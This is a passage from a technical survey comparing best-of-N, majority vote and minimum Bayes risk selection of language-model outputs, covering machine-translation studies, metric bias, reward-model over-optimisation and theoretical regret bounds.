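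The last column shows that this conclusion has limits. With the wrong question attached, best-of-N on the Llama pools did no better than a single output, so these scorers do respond to a visible mismatch. Deleting the question also removes less information than it seems to, because a solution usually repeats the question's important numbers. Other scorers may differ. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tested two step-level scorers and found that only one penalised solutions to the wrong question.

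Still, a preference for coherent working would cause the kind of error that best-of-N is most vulnerable to. Suppose a solution is based on misreading "at least three" as "exactly three" but contains no other mistake. Its steps follow from one another and its numbers match those in the question, so a scorer that mostly rewards coherence could rate it above a correct solution with clumsier working. In a vote, the misreading wins only if enough solutions share it to make its answer the most common.

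## Machine translation: the candidate closest to all the others

Neural translation systems traditionally look for the mode, the most probable complete translation. The model assigns a probability to every possible text in the target language, but no algorithm can check them all. The usual search algorithm, beam search, builds translations from left to right and keeps only a few of the most probable beginnings at each step, so it can miss the mode.

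Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the mode, the model's most probable translation. Each extra token lowers a text's total log-probability, so the search can drop an unfinished translation, and every text that begins with it, once it scores below the best complete translation found so far. They tested an English-to-German model on 2,169 news sentences. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string, an end marker with nothing before it.

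| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token each time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beginnings kept | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many word sequences it shares with a human translation, called the reference. Beam search did well here because it failed to find the most probable translation, or mode. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the mode was almost always empty. A larger and better model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Dividing the log-probability by the length brought translations back to a normal length. Even then, exact search scored slightly below ordinary beam search, 36.4 BLEU versus 37.0, on the half of the test set for which the team could run it.

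Stahlberg and Byrne blame the model for failing to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the main fault is seeking the mode. A sentence usually has many good translations, so the probability is divided among them.

Suppose a sentence has 12 places where three wordings are equally good, giving $3^{12}$ = 531,441 good translations. If the model divides 99% of the probability equally among them, each gets about 1.9 in a million. An empty string with a probability of one in 100,000 would be five times as probable as any of them, even though 100,000 samples would contain it only about once. Longer sentences offer more choices of wording, so each good translation is even less probable, but the empty string's probability isn't divided this way because it has only one form.

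Eikema and Aziz found such spread-out distributions in six systems that translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. On test sentences, 1,000 samples covered only 7 to 9% of the probability for German and English, and less than 1% for the other languages. For more than 40% of the German and English sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Depending on the system, the empty string appeared among the samples for 2.8% to 33.3% of sentences, and in those cases about 1.2 times in 1,000. The samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word frequencies, while beam search outputs were usually too short.

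This evidence supports using the model as a source of samples, but it doesn't fully explain why the mode is bad. Eikema and Aziz call the mode "essentially arbitrary" because it holds so little probability. But an arbitrary translation should be about as good as a random sample, and an empty one is far worse. *Making the Most of your Model* agrees that the mode is inadequate but looks instead for what causes bad modes. One possible cause is that correct translations split their probability among many paraphrases, while an error that can take only one form keeps all of its probability. The empty translation is one such error, and an untranslated copy of the source sentence is another. Earlier work that Eikema and Aziz cite found that models also give these copies too much probability.

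### From expected quality to a vote

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) avoids the problem by giving similar translations credit for each other. Let $u(r, y')$ measure how good a candidate $y'$ is when compared with a human translation $r$. Human translators would produce different versions with probabilities $P_{\text{human}}(r \mid x)$, so the ideal choice has the highest expected score over all of them. Nobody knows $P_{\text{human}}$, so MBR uses the model's distribution in its place:

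$$\arg\max_{y'} \sum_r P_{\text{human}}(r \mid x)\, u(r, y') \;\approx\; \arg\max_{y'} \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, u(y, y')$$

Averaging over the samples instead of summing over all texts then gives the MBR rule. Using the model's distribution is the riskier of the two steps. It assumes that the model is a good substitute for the true distribution, as Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*.

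This also explains why MBR becomes majority vote when $u$ only checks whether two final answers match. The expected score of a candidate is then

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, \mathbf{1}[\text{ans}(y) = \text{ans}(y')] = p(\text{ans}(y') \mid x)$$

which is the probability of its final answer. The best candidate is one with the most probable answer, and with $N$ samples the estimate of that probability is the answer's share of the votes. If $u$ instead demands that the whole texts match, MBR returns the mode of whole texts, which is what went wrong in translation.

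Other measures of similarity lead to other best outputs. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, consider questions with several right answers, such as which oceans border the United States. If the loss is the number of items on which two lists differ, the best list contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. That list may not match any single sample. Bertsch and colleagues relate MBR to kernel density estimation, a statistical method in which every data point adds some weight to its neighbourhood. Seen this way, MBR still picks the peak of a distribution, but one smoothed so that similar texts count together. The idea also applies to other open-ended outputs, such as summaries and code.

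### Four translations of one sentence

Take the German sentence "Der Zug kommt um acht an", which means that the train arrives at eight. Suppose a model produces four translations:

- A: The train arrives at eight.
- B: The train gets in at eight.
- C: The train arrives at eight o'clock.
- D: The train leaves at eight.

Voting on whole texts produces a four-way tie. For MBR, we can measure the similarity of two translations as the number of distinct words they share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. A and B share four of seven words ("the", "train", "at" and "eight"), so their similarity is 4/7, or about 0.57.

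| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.57 | – | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.83 | 0.50 | – | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| D | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.57 | – | 0.60 |

The averages leave out each translation's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to every row. MBR returns A, which is correct, but ranks D, which turns an arrival into a departure, above B, which is also correct. This is because word overlap penalises "gets in" for being two unusual words but barely penalises "leaves" for its wrong meaning. If a better measure gave 0.9 to pairs with the same meaning and 0.3 to the rest, A, B and C would each average 0.7 and D would come last with 0.3.

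### Learned measures of similarity

Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR, a measure based on matching words, both to choose translations and to score them. MBR averaged 28.8 on the test sentences and beam search 28.6. MBR did better on average for Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, but worse for German, where it scored 34.4 and beam search 37.1. An oracle that picked the sample closest to the human translation averaged 32.0, so the samples included better translations than the ones MBR chose.

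A measure that recognises paraphrases should do better, and Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, tested this with human ratings. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a model with 375 million parameters and ran MBR with five measures. BLEU and chrF count shared sequences of words and of characters. YiSi compares numerical representations of words. The two versions of BLEURT are neural networks trained on human ratings to judge a candidate against a reference. Professional translators then marked errors in the results, with 5 points for a major error and 1 for most minor ones. The results for English to German were:

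| Output | Average log-probability | Error points per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | −11.5 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | −13.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | −11.4 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | −24.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 0.39 |

Only the two BLEURT versions were significantly better than beam search. From German to English, BLEURT v0.2 lowered the average from beam search's already low 0.35 error points to 0.27.

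The overlap-based measures mostly chose the common wordings that beam search also finds. BLEURT chose much less probable translations that, like the human ones, used different words. The gain therefore depended on the measure of closeness as well as on being central in the pool. MBR with BLEURT is a hybrid of the two approaches to selection, because it compares each candidate with the rest of the pool but does so using a scorer trained on human ratings.

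For English to German, Freitag and colleagues ranked all 1,000 candidates by their BLEURT similarity to a human translation. The candidate that MBR chose had a median rank of 8, compared with 181 for the beam search output. The candidate closest to a different human translation had a median rank of 18. By this measure, averaging over a thousand imperfect samples was a better guide than one professional translation, because a single translator's choice of words is partly arbitrary. However, the ranks may overstate MBR's advantage, because the study used BLEURT both to select candidates and to rank them.

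MBR needs a good generator. When Freitag and colleagues used a smaller model with 93 million parameters, MBR with BLEURT lowered the translators' ratings from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6, whereas with the larger model it had raised them from 4.47 to 4.67. BLEURT had predicted a small improvement for the small model, so human ratings were needed to notice the damage.

This method also takes a lot of computation. BLEURT's score can change when the candidate and the reference are swapped, so comparing 1,000 samples with one another takes a million comparisons per sentence. But comparing each of the 1,000 candidates with only five random samples takes 5,000 comparisons, and it still gave a large improvement over beam search by BLEURT's own scores.

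### Comparisons with reference-free scores

Some trained scorers rate a translation using the source sentence but no reference translation, which translation researchers call quality estimation. Choosing the candidate with the highest rating is the same as best-of-N, and it needs $N$ scores instead of $N^2$.

Freitag and colleagues compared this with MBR on the English-to-German samples from their larger model, using two of the best reference-free scorers at the time. On the scale from 0 to 6, the translators' average ratings were:

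| Selector | Rating |
|---|---|
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 4.67 |
| Beam search | 4.47 |
| Best-of-N with COMET-QE 2020 | 4.05 |
| Best-of-N with COMET-QE 2021 | 3.44 |

Some of the translations that best-of-N chose had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source sentence. As on the mathematics problems, one overrated candidate was enough to make best-of-N fail. An unrelated sentence has little in common with the other samples, so MBR gives it a low average and can help keep best-of-N from choosing it. This safeguard was especially valuable here because the candidates came from unrestricted sampling and many were poor translations.

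Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a large language model, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 samples per passage with epsilon sampling, which excludes very improbable tokens and so removes many of the worst translations. Human raters marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, on a scale where 0 is best and 25 worst. The table gives average error scores by type of text for the two pairs where the raters judged the most selectors. "Greedy" means taking the most probable next token each time, without selecting among candidates. MetricX and COMET-22 compare a candidate with a reference, while MetricX-QE and CometKiwi-23 need no reference.

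| Text | Greedy | MBR, MetricX | Best-of-N, MetricX-QE | MBR, COMET-22 | Best-of-N, CometKiwi-23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German news | 1.95 | 3.47 | 3.28 | 1.99 | 3.74 |
| English–German reviews | 3.66 | 3.30 | 2.80 | 3.90 | 4.07 |
| English–German social media | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.87 |
| English–German speech | 3.59 | 3.37 | 2.60 | 2.97 | 3.83 |
| Chinese–English news | 3.56 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.36 | 4.16 |
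| Chinese–English reviews | 2.28 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 2.45 | 2.62 |
| Chinese–English manuals | 1.70 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.01 | 2.21 |

MBR with COMET-22 produced fewer errors than best-of-N with CometKiwi-23 on all seven types of text. With the MetricX scorers, best-of-N was better on four types and MBR on two. MBR therefore had no general advantage here, and the choice of scorer mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. Across the six language pairs, neither rule generally improved on greedy output when used with a single scorer. Only one person rated each translation, and few of the differences within a single type of text are statistically significant.

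Kovacs and colleagues suggest that better generators explain the change since 2021. The raters found fewer errors in Gemini's greedy translations than in the professional references. Selection with one scorer still tended to make translations more fluent in widely used languages, but there was little room to improve fluency, and accuracy often got worse.

*When is more search useful?* (Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins, 2026) compared the rules using four newer models and 1,024 candidates per sentence, but no human ratings. It measured quality with COMET-22, which was also the similarity measure for MBR, so its results can't establish which rule gives better translations. They do show that extra samples help some sentences more than others. In one model's pools, about 60% of sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many others kept improving.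 The sentences that gained most tended to be those where the model's uncertainty about the next token was highest.

Reference-free scorers may have become less useful as translations have improved. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) compared the scorers' rankings with human ones on sets of eight translations by different systems, including leading language models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the best scorer reached 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian. Language models that compared the translations two at a time reached up to 23.1 and 30.8, respectively. They ranked the translations by number of wins and had the model judge each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the verdict.

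Like MBR, this tournament compares candidates with each other, but each comparison picks the better translation instead of measuring similarity. Even the best judge's first choice matched the human favourite for only 37% of the Russian texts, compared with 12.5% by chance. Wu, Troshin and colleagues did not test MBR.

### Metric bias

MBR outputs look best under the measure used to choose them. Kovacs and colleagues call this metric bias, and it makes MBR vulnerable to the same over-optimisation as best-of-N. If a similarity measure fails to penalise some kind of error, a large pool gives MBR many chances to pick a translation with that error.

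Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, show the effect with pools of 20 English-to-Chinese translations. Higher scores are better.

| Selection | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

When MBR used one of the two neural measures, the score on that measure rose and the score on the other fell slightly. The drop in chrF is harder to interpret, since a good paraphrase also shares fewer characters with the reference. Pombal and colleagues found the same bias with a language model as the judge. MBR with Prometheus 2 raised the score Prometheus 2 gave from 3.54 to 4.06 and lowered the COMET-22 score.

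A common precaution is to select translations with one measure and evaluate them with another. This often fails because the neural measures have similar designs and training data, and so share some errors. In the Gemini experiment, the translations selected with MetricX-QE scored higher than the greedy ones on six other neural measures, even though human raters found more errors in the selected translations.

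One of Kovacs and colleagues' examples shows how a bad translation can win. In the Chinese source, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller says "not yet" and that it could ship in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock yet, as did MBR with another measure, XCOMET. The rater gave that translation 10 penalty points for accuracy errors, while the greedy translation had none. Kovacs and colleagues suspect that MetricX is prone to this because it compares a candidate only with the other samples, not with the source sentence. If a mistranslation is common among the samples, each copy raises the others' scores, and MBR fails as a majority vote does when the majority is wrong.

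Of the remedies tested, combining several measures worked best. Each measure ranks all 128 candidates, and the selector returns the one with the best average rank. An ensemble of neural measures and simple overlap measures made significantly fewer errors than greedy output overall, and it was the best system for five of the six language pairs. Different measures miss different errors, so a translation that exploits a weakness in one measure usually ranks lower on the others. In the shipping example, COMET-22 and CometKiwi-23 gave the mistranslation low scores, and the ensembles avoided it.

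They also tried a two-step remedy that takes less computation. A reference-free score first reduces the pool, for instance to 32 candidates, and MBR then chooses among those. With several measures at the second step, the chosen translations had fewer errors than greedy output on most of the text types in the table. When both steps used MetricX scorers, the results were less consistent, and on Chinese manuals the error score rose from 1.70 to 2.76.

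Pombal and colleagues address the evaluation instead of the selection. Their method, MintAdjust, learns how one measure's scores normally relate to those of many others, using translations chosen without any of the measures. If a system used that measure in MBR, its score on the measure is inflated, so MintAdjust replaces it with one predicted from the other measures. On human-rated translations from a 2024 competition, MintAdjust ranked systems and individual translations more accurately than leading measures for most language pairs. It can show that an apparent improvement isn't real, but it doesn't improve the translation.

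These remedies don't help if the generator is a poor substitute for human translators. Daheim and colleagues draw the samples from several versions of a model, so that a mistake that only one version makes gets less support. They found better outputs and fewer fabricated statements, with larger gains when the versions differed more. With four models and 50 samples from each, comparing every output with every other requires computing 40,000 scores.

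### What theory guarantees

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, prove a limit on how far MBR can fall short. They compare the output it chooses with the best possible text, meaning the one with the highest average similarity to what people would write. The difference, or regret, is on a scale from 0 to 1. With $n$ samples, and with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

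$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{36\sqrt{d \ln d}}{n} + 2W$$

The first two terms come from the limited number of samples, and they shrink towards zero as the pool grows. Once $n$ is large, the first is much larger than the second, so halving the error from sampling takes about four times as many samples. In the third term, $W$ is a distance between the distributions of human and model translations, measured by how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. More samples don't reduce it. MBR with many samples therefore comes close to the best choice if the model's translations are distributed much like human ones.

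The proof assumes that the samples are plain random draws from the model, and that the similarity measure turns each text into a list of $d$ numbers, multiplies two lists entry by entry, and adds up the products. Some measures work this way, but COMET and MetricX do not, so the theorem doesn't cover the measures used in much of the evidence from translation.

The bound is also too loose to guide practice. With $d = 768$, a common size for such lists, and $\delta = 0.05$, the first two terms add up to about 2.7 for 1,000 samples. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until the pool has nearly 3,000 samples. Ichihara and colleagues derive a similar bound for seeking the mode and show that, with enough samples, the MBR bound is smaller. This suggests that MBR has an advantage but doesn't prove it, because a smaller upper bound on the error doesn't imply a smaller error.

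The theorem also takes the similarity measure as given. A separate result by Ichihara and colleagues allows for errors in the measure, which add a term to the bound proportional to the largest error. Like the distance between the model and human translators, this term stays the same however many samples the pool contains.

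## Best-of-N when the number of samples grows

In the theory of MBR, a larger pool reduces one kind of error without affecting the others. A larger pool can help or hurt best-of-N, because it is more likely to contain a correct output but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly.

Huang and colleagues measured both effects on GSM8K. They generated about 20,000 solutions to each question with several small open models and drew pools of up to 8,192 from them. With OASST, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell as the pool grew, while the score of the chosen solution kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single sample to 8,192 samples.

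| Generator | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +4.1 | +12.1 | +13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +1.2 | +5.7 | +5.9 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +22.5 | +58.3 | +63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +11.5 | +27.4 | +30.5 |

Choosing the highest-scored of 8,192 solutions with the OASST reward model gave worse results than taking the first solution. The three larger reward models still improved results, so a large pool hurts only when the scorer is weak.

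Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how best-of-N performance changes with the number of samples, using Llama-3.2-3B as the generator. Best-of-N with OASST peaked at 79.3% on GSM8K and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

Earlier studies also found that output quality can fall as the number of samples grows. Cobbe and colleagues saw something similar in 2021 when a trained verifier chose among solutions to mathematics problems, as Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) recount in a paper on choosing robot actions with best-of-N. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that the true quality of the chosen output improves and later drops when the reward model is imperfect. Noisy human ratings can also cause this pattern. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk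 Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment with 25% noise in the training labels, about the rate at which human raters disagree, in which quality fell beyond 16 samples. In the paper's own test of a reward model trained on little data, quality fell beyond 32 samples.

### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose each output's true quality $q$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's score is $s = q + e$, where the error $e$ is also standard normal and independent of $q$. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages $2.51\sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$.

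Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any given score:

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{s}{2}$$

The winner's expected quality is therefore only about 1.77. The other half of its score is selection error. The output won partly because the reward model overrated it. An oracle choosing from the same pool would average 2.51.

Noise of this kind reduces the gain from selection but never reverses it. If the error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, the selected sample's expected quality is $m_N / \sqrt{1 + \sigma^2}$. This keeps rising with $N$ even when the scorer is very noisy. At $\sigma = 3$, the best of 100 still has an expected quality of 0.79, compared with 0 for a single sample. Normal noise therefore can't explain the fall on GSM8K.

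Rare, large scoring errors can make best-of-N worse as N grows. For example, a scorer could measure true quality exactly, except that it gives an enormous score to one in every 1,000 outputs, regardless of quality. It would still rank 99.9% of pairs correctly. Best-of-N with this scorer finds the best output if none of the N samples is mis-scored, which happens with probability $0.999^N$. Otherwise it returns a mis-scored output, which is no better on average than a random sample.

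| Samples | Normal noise: winner's score | Normal noise: winner's quality | Rare glitches: winner's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

At 100 samples the scorer with rare glitches is the better of the two, and at 10,000 it is useless.

The same thing happens when outputs are simply right or wrong. In the Gumbel model, a right output got a fixed bonus $d$ on top of its noise, and beyond a certain size a larger pool made no difference. That was a consequence of the noise's shape. Rakhsha and colleagues' constant $c$, which replaces $e^d$ for other kinds of noise, is the limit of this ratio as the threshold $t$ rises:

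$$\frac{P(d + e > t)}{P(e > t)}$$

A larger pool raises the winning score and therefore $t$. The table uses a bonus of $d = 1$ and a model whose outputs are right 30% of the time.

| Noise | Ratio at $t = 2$ | At $t = 3$ | At $t = 4$ | Accuracy in the limit of a very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.0 | 16.9 | 42.6 | 100% |
| Exponential, $P(e > t) = e^{-t}$ | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 54% |
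| Power law, $P(e > t) = 1/t^2$ | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 30% |

Under normal noise, an extra point of luck becomes less likely as the score rises, so the bonus matters more. Under exponential noise, an extra point is equally likely at every score, so accuracy levels off. Under power-law noise, a score of 100 is almost as likely as 99 by luck alone, so a bonus of 1 hardly matters at such high scores. Best-of-N then beats a single sample when the pool is moderate, but its accuracy falls back to 30% as the pool grows.

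Accuracy with OASST fell below that of a single sample, which does not happen in any of these cases. If right and wrong outputs have the same noise and the right ones get a bonus, a right output is always at least as likely as a wrong one to pass a threshold. OASST must therefore give its very highest scores disproportionately to wrong solutions. One plausible reason is that reward models learn in training to give higher scores to certain formats and surface patterns, which Yu, Wu and Block describe as a known weakness.

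### What best-of-N can guarantee

Huang and colleagues turn this into bounds on regret, here the expected true reward of a good reference strategy minus that of the selector. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary outputs, and $C$ the coverage coefficient, which is large when the generator gives good outputs little probability. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most about

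$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term covers the risk that the pool contains nothing good, and it shrinks as the pool grows, while the second term grows. With $N$ samples, best-of-N can return a given output at most $N$ times as often as a single sample would, because the output must first appear in the pool. The average squared error on the chosen outputs can therefore be up to $N$ times the ordinary average, and the root-mean-square error up to $\sqrt{N}$ times.

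If the scorer with rare glitches rates outputs from 0 to 1 and is completely wrong about one in 1,000, its mean squared error is 0.001. The second term then reaches 1, the full length of the scale, at 1,000 samples.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a given pool size, there is a problem on which the regret of best-of-N is about $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. Whatever $N$ is chosen, some problem leaves a regret of at least about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. The regret that no selector can avoid is lower, about $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and coverage is good, these last two bounds are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. These are worst cases, and the theorems don't establish how often real reward models come near them.

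Di and colleagues show that majority vote has no better guarantee than best-of-N. Extra samples don't help majority vote if a wrong answer is more probable than the right one, and weighting the votes by score doesn't always help either, even if the scores are exact. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.4 and deserves half credit, while the right answer has probability 0.05 and deserves full credit. The wrong answer wins the weighted vote, 0.20 to 0.05. Best-of-N fails on a different kind of problem, where wrong answers have inflated scores, and more samples don't reliably fix that either.

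### Removing the rare answers first

Di and colleagues' own rule, Best-of-Majority, uses frequency as a filter:

1. Draw $N$ outputs and count how often each final answer appears.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold $\alpha$.
3. Return the highest-scored answer among those left.

The argument for the second step is short. Let $p(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ and $\Delta(a)$ the reward model's error on it. The mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ is a sum of terms $p(a)\,\Delta(a)^2$, and no term can exceed the sum, so

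$$|\Delta(a)| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p(a)}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, the reward model can be wrong by a full point about an answer with probability 1 in 2,500, but by at most 0.1 about an answer with probability 4%. A frequent answer may well be wrong, but its score can't be far off unless the reward model is bad on average. This justification for choosing typical answers differs from the one for voting and relies on a weaker assumption, because the right answer doesn't have to be the most common.

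The right answer itself has probability $1/C$. With the threshold at $\alpha = 3/(4C)$ and enough samples, it almost certainly survives the filter, while answers with a probability below $1/(4C)$ almost certainly don't. The regret is then at most

$$\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + O\!\left(\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon\right) + O\!\left(C e^{-N/(32C)}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the reward model's error on the right answer. Only the last term depends on the pool size, and it goes to zero. Di and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on the rest by more than a constant factor.

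They tested the rule with 500 solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, scored by AceMath-7B:

| Rule | Copies an answer needs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | 83.6% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.003$ | 2 | 86.0% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.005$ | 3 | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, $\alpha = 0.015$ | 8 | 87.4% |
| Majority vote | – | 86.4% |

The lowest threshold removes only answers that appeared once in 500 attempts, and that alone closes most of the gap between best-of-N and the vote. Whether filtering beats the vote is much less certain, because one percentage point is five problems and the 87.4% comes from the best of several thresholds tried on the same problems.

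For the best-of-N row, Di and colleagues also changed the usual rule by averaging the scores of all solutions that shared an answer before comparing answers. Averaging removes most of the luck from a common answer's score but leaves a one-off answer's score unchanged, so this version is probably more likely than ordinary best-of-N to choose a one-off answer with a lucky score. As they increased the pool from 100 to 2,000 solutions on the 2024 AIME, best-of-N tended to get worse, while Best-of-Majority stayed about level and beat both other rules from 200 solutions on.

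Setting the threshold requires guessing how probable the right answer is, and if the guess is too high, the method discards the right answer. Like Majority-of-the-Bests, it also needs answers that a program can count.

### Mixing typicality into the score

Essays and chat replies hardly ever repeat, so frequency has to enter some other way. Huang and colleagues do it by making the choice partly random. Their algorithm, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each output in the pool the weight

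$$w(y) = \max\!\left(0, \frac{\hat{r}(x, y) - \lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

and sets $\lambda$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts. A small $\beta$ brings the result close to best-of-N and a large one brings it close to a plain random sample. The formula comes from maximising the expected score minus a penalty on distributions that make rare outputs much more probable than the generator did. The penalty is where the pessimism comes in, since rare outputs are the ones whose scores deserve the least trust.

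In the invented pool of ten solutions to the multiples problem, best-of-N returns the tidy but wrong solution with the answer 46. With $\beta = 0.2$, pessimistic selection returns 47, the right answer, 66% of the time, 46 about 23% of the time and 48 about 11%. Four solutions reach 47, each with a fair score, and their combined chance of selection is higher than the top scorer's. A common answer therefore benefits even though the method doesn't count answers.

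On GSM8K with OASST as the scorer, best-of-N lost accuracy with all four generators in the table, while pessimistic selection with a tuned $\beta$ gained between 0.3% and 5.2%. For any fixed $\beta$, pessimistic selection also has a theoretical lower bound on performance that holds however large the pool grows. The drawback is a smaller gain when the scorer is good. With ArmoRM and Mistral-7B, best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.7% and pessimistic selection by 53.2%.

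**Soft best-of-N** is a simpler random rule that returns output $i$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\hat{r}(x, y_i))$, where a larger $\beta$ now means a stronger preference for high scores. In the pool of ten, $\beta = 5$ returns 47 about 57% of the time. At $\beta = 50$ the rule is nearly the same as best-of-N and returns 46 about 97% of the time. Huang and colleagues point out that exponential rules like this can fail to achieve the best possible regret whatever the value of $\beta$.

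Khattar and colleagues tested best-of-N on a robot-control model that proposes short sequences of movements. A physics simulator with deliberately added errors scored the proposals. Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, going from one proposal to 75 raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an error-free simulator. More samples helped on average but hurt in particular groups of tasks. In the hardest tasks near people, with a simulated arm that over-reacted to commands, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 proposals to 70% at 75.

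With more proposals to choose from, the selection picked more movements that the simulator wrongly predicted to be safe. The team reran the selection on saved proposals, allowing only movements with a safe prediction, and the number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

Soft selection from 75 proposals raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm under-reacted, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it over-reacted. With random errors in object positions, the rate rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These results come from the better settings among several the team tried, and no single $\beta$ was best for every kind of error.

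**MBR-regularised best-of-N**, from Jinnai and colleagues, isn't random. It adds the average similarity from MBR to the reward score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \left[ \hat{r}(x, y_i) + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_j) \right]$$

The ten solutions make a good test because best-of-N and MBR both fail on them. Best-of-N chose solution 9, which has a score of 0.88 but an average similarity of only 0.24 to the other nine. MBR chose one of the three solutions with the crude error 53, which have a similarity of 0.40 but a best score of only 0.42. Solution 1, which is correct, comes second on both criteria, with a score of 0.81 and a similarity of 0.33, and has the highest total for any $\beta$ between about 0.8 and 5.8. A mixture of criteria works best when, as here, each wrong solution does well on one criterion and badly on the other.

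Jinnai and colleagues sampled up to 128 replies to each instruction from two open models. They used three reward models whose rankings correlated at only 0.32 to 0.40 with those of Eurus, a stronger reward model that served as the judge. By Eurus's scores, the mixed rule beat both best-of-N and MBR in most settings, on general instructions and on conversations that tested helpfulness and harmlessness. The suitable $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 20, depending on the task and the scale of the scores, but about ten examples were enough to find a good value. No humans rated the replies, so the gains were measured only by Eurus's scores.

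Another penalty, based on the probability the generator assigned to each reply, didn't improve on best-of-N in most cases. A reply's probability was only weakly related to how close the reply was to the centre of the pool. A similarity measure treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as near-duplicates, but the generator assigns each a separate probability.

Yu, Wu and Block measure typicality from the reward model's internal activations instead. They train a small network to predict those activations on the generator's ordinary outputs. The network predicts well on outputs like those it was trained on and badly on unusual ones, so its prediction error measures how unusual an output is. Their selector, which they call caution, subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward score. They also test the penalty by itself, choosing the least unusual output and ignoring the reward score.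 The table gives peak accuracy over all pool sizes, followed by accuracy at 512 samples.

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
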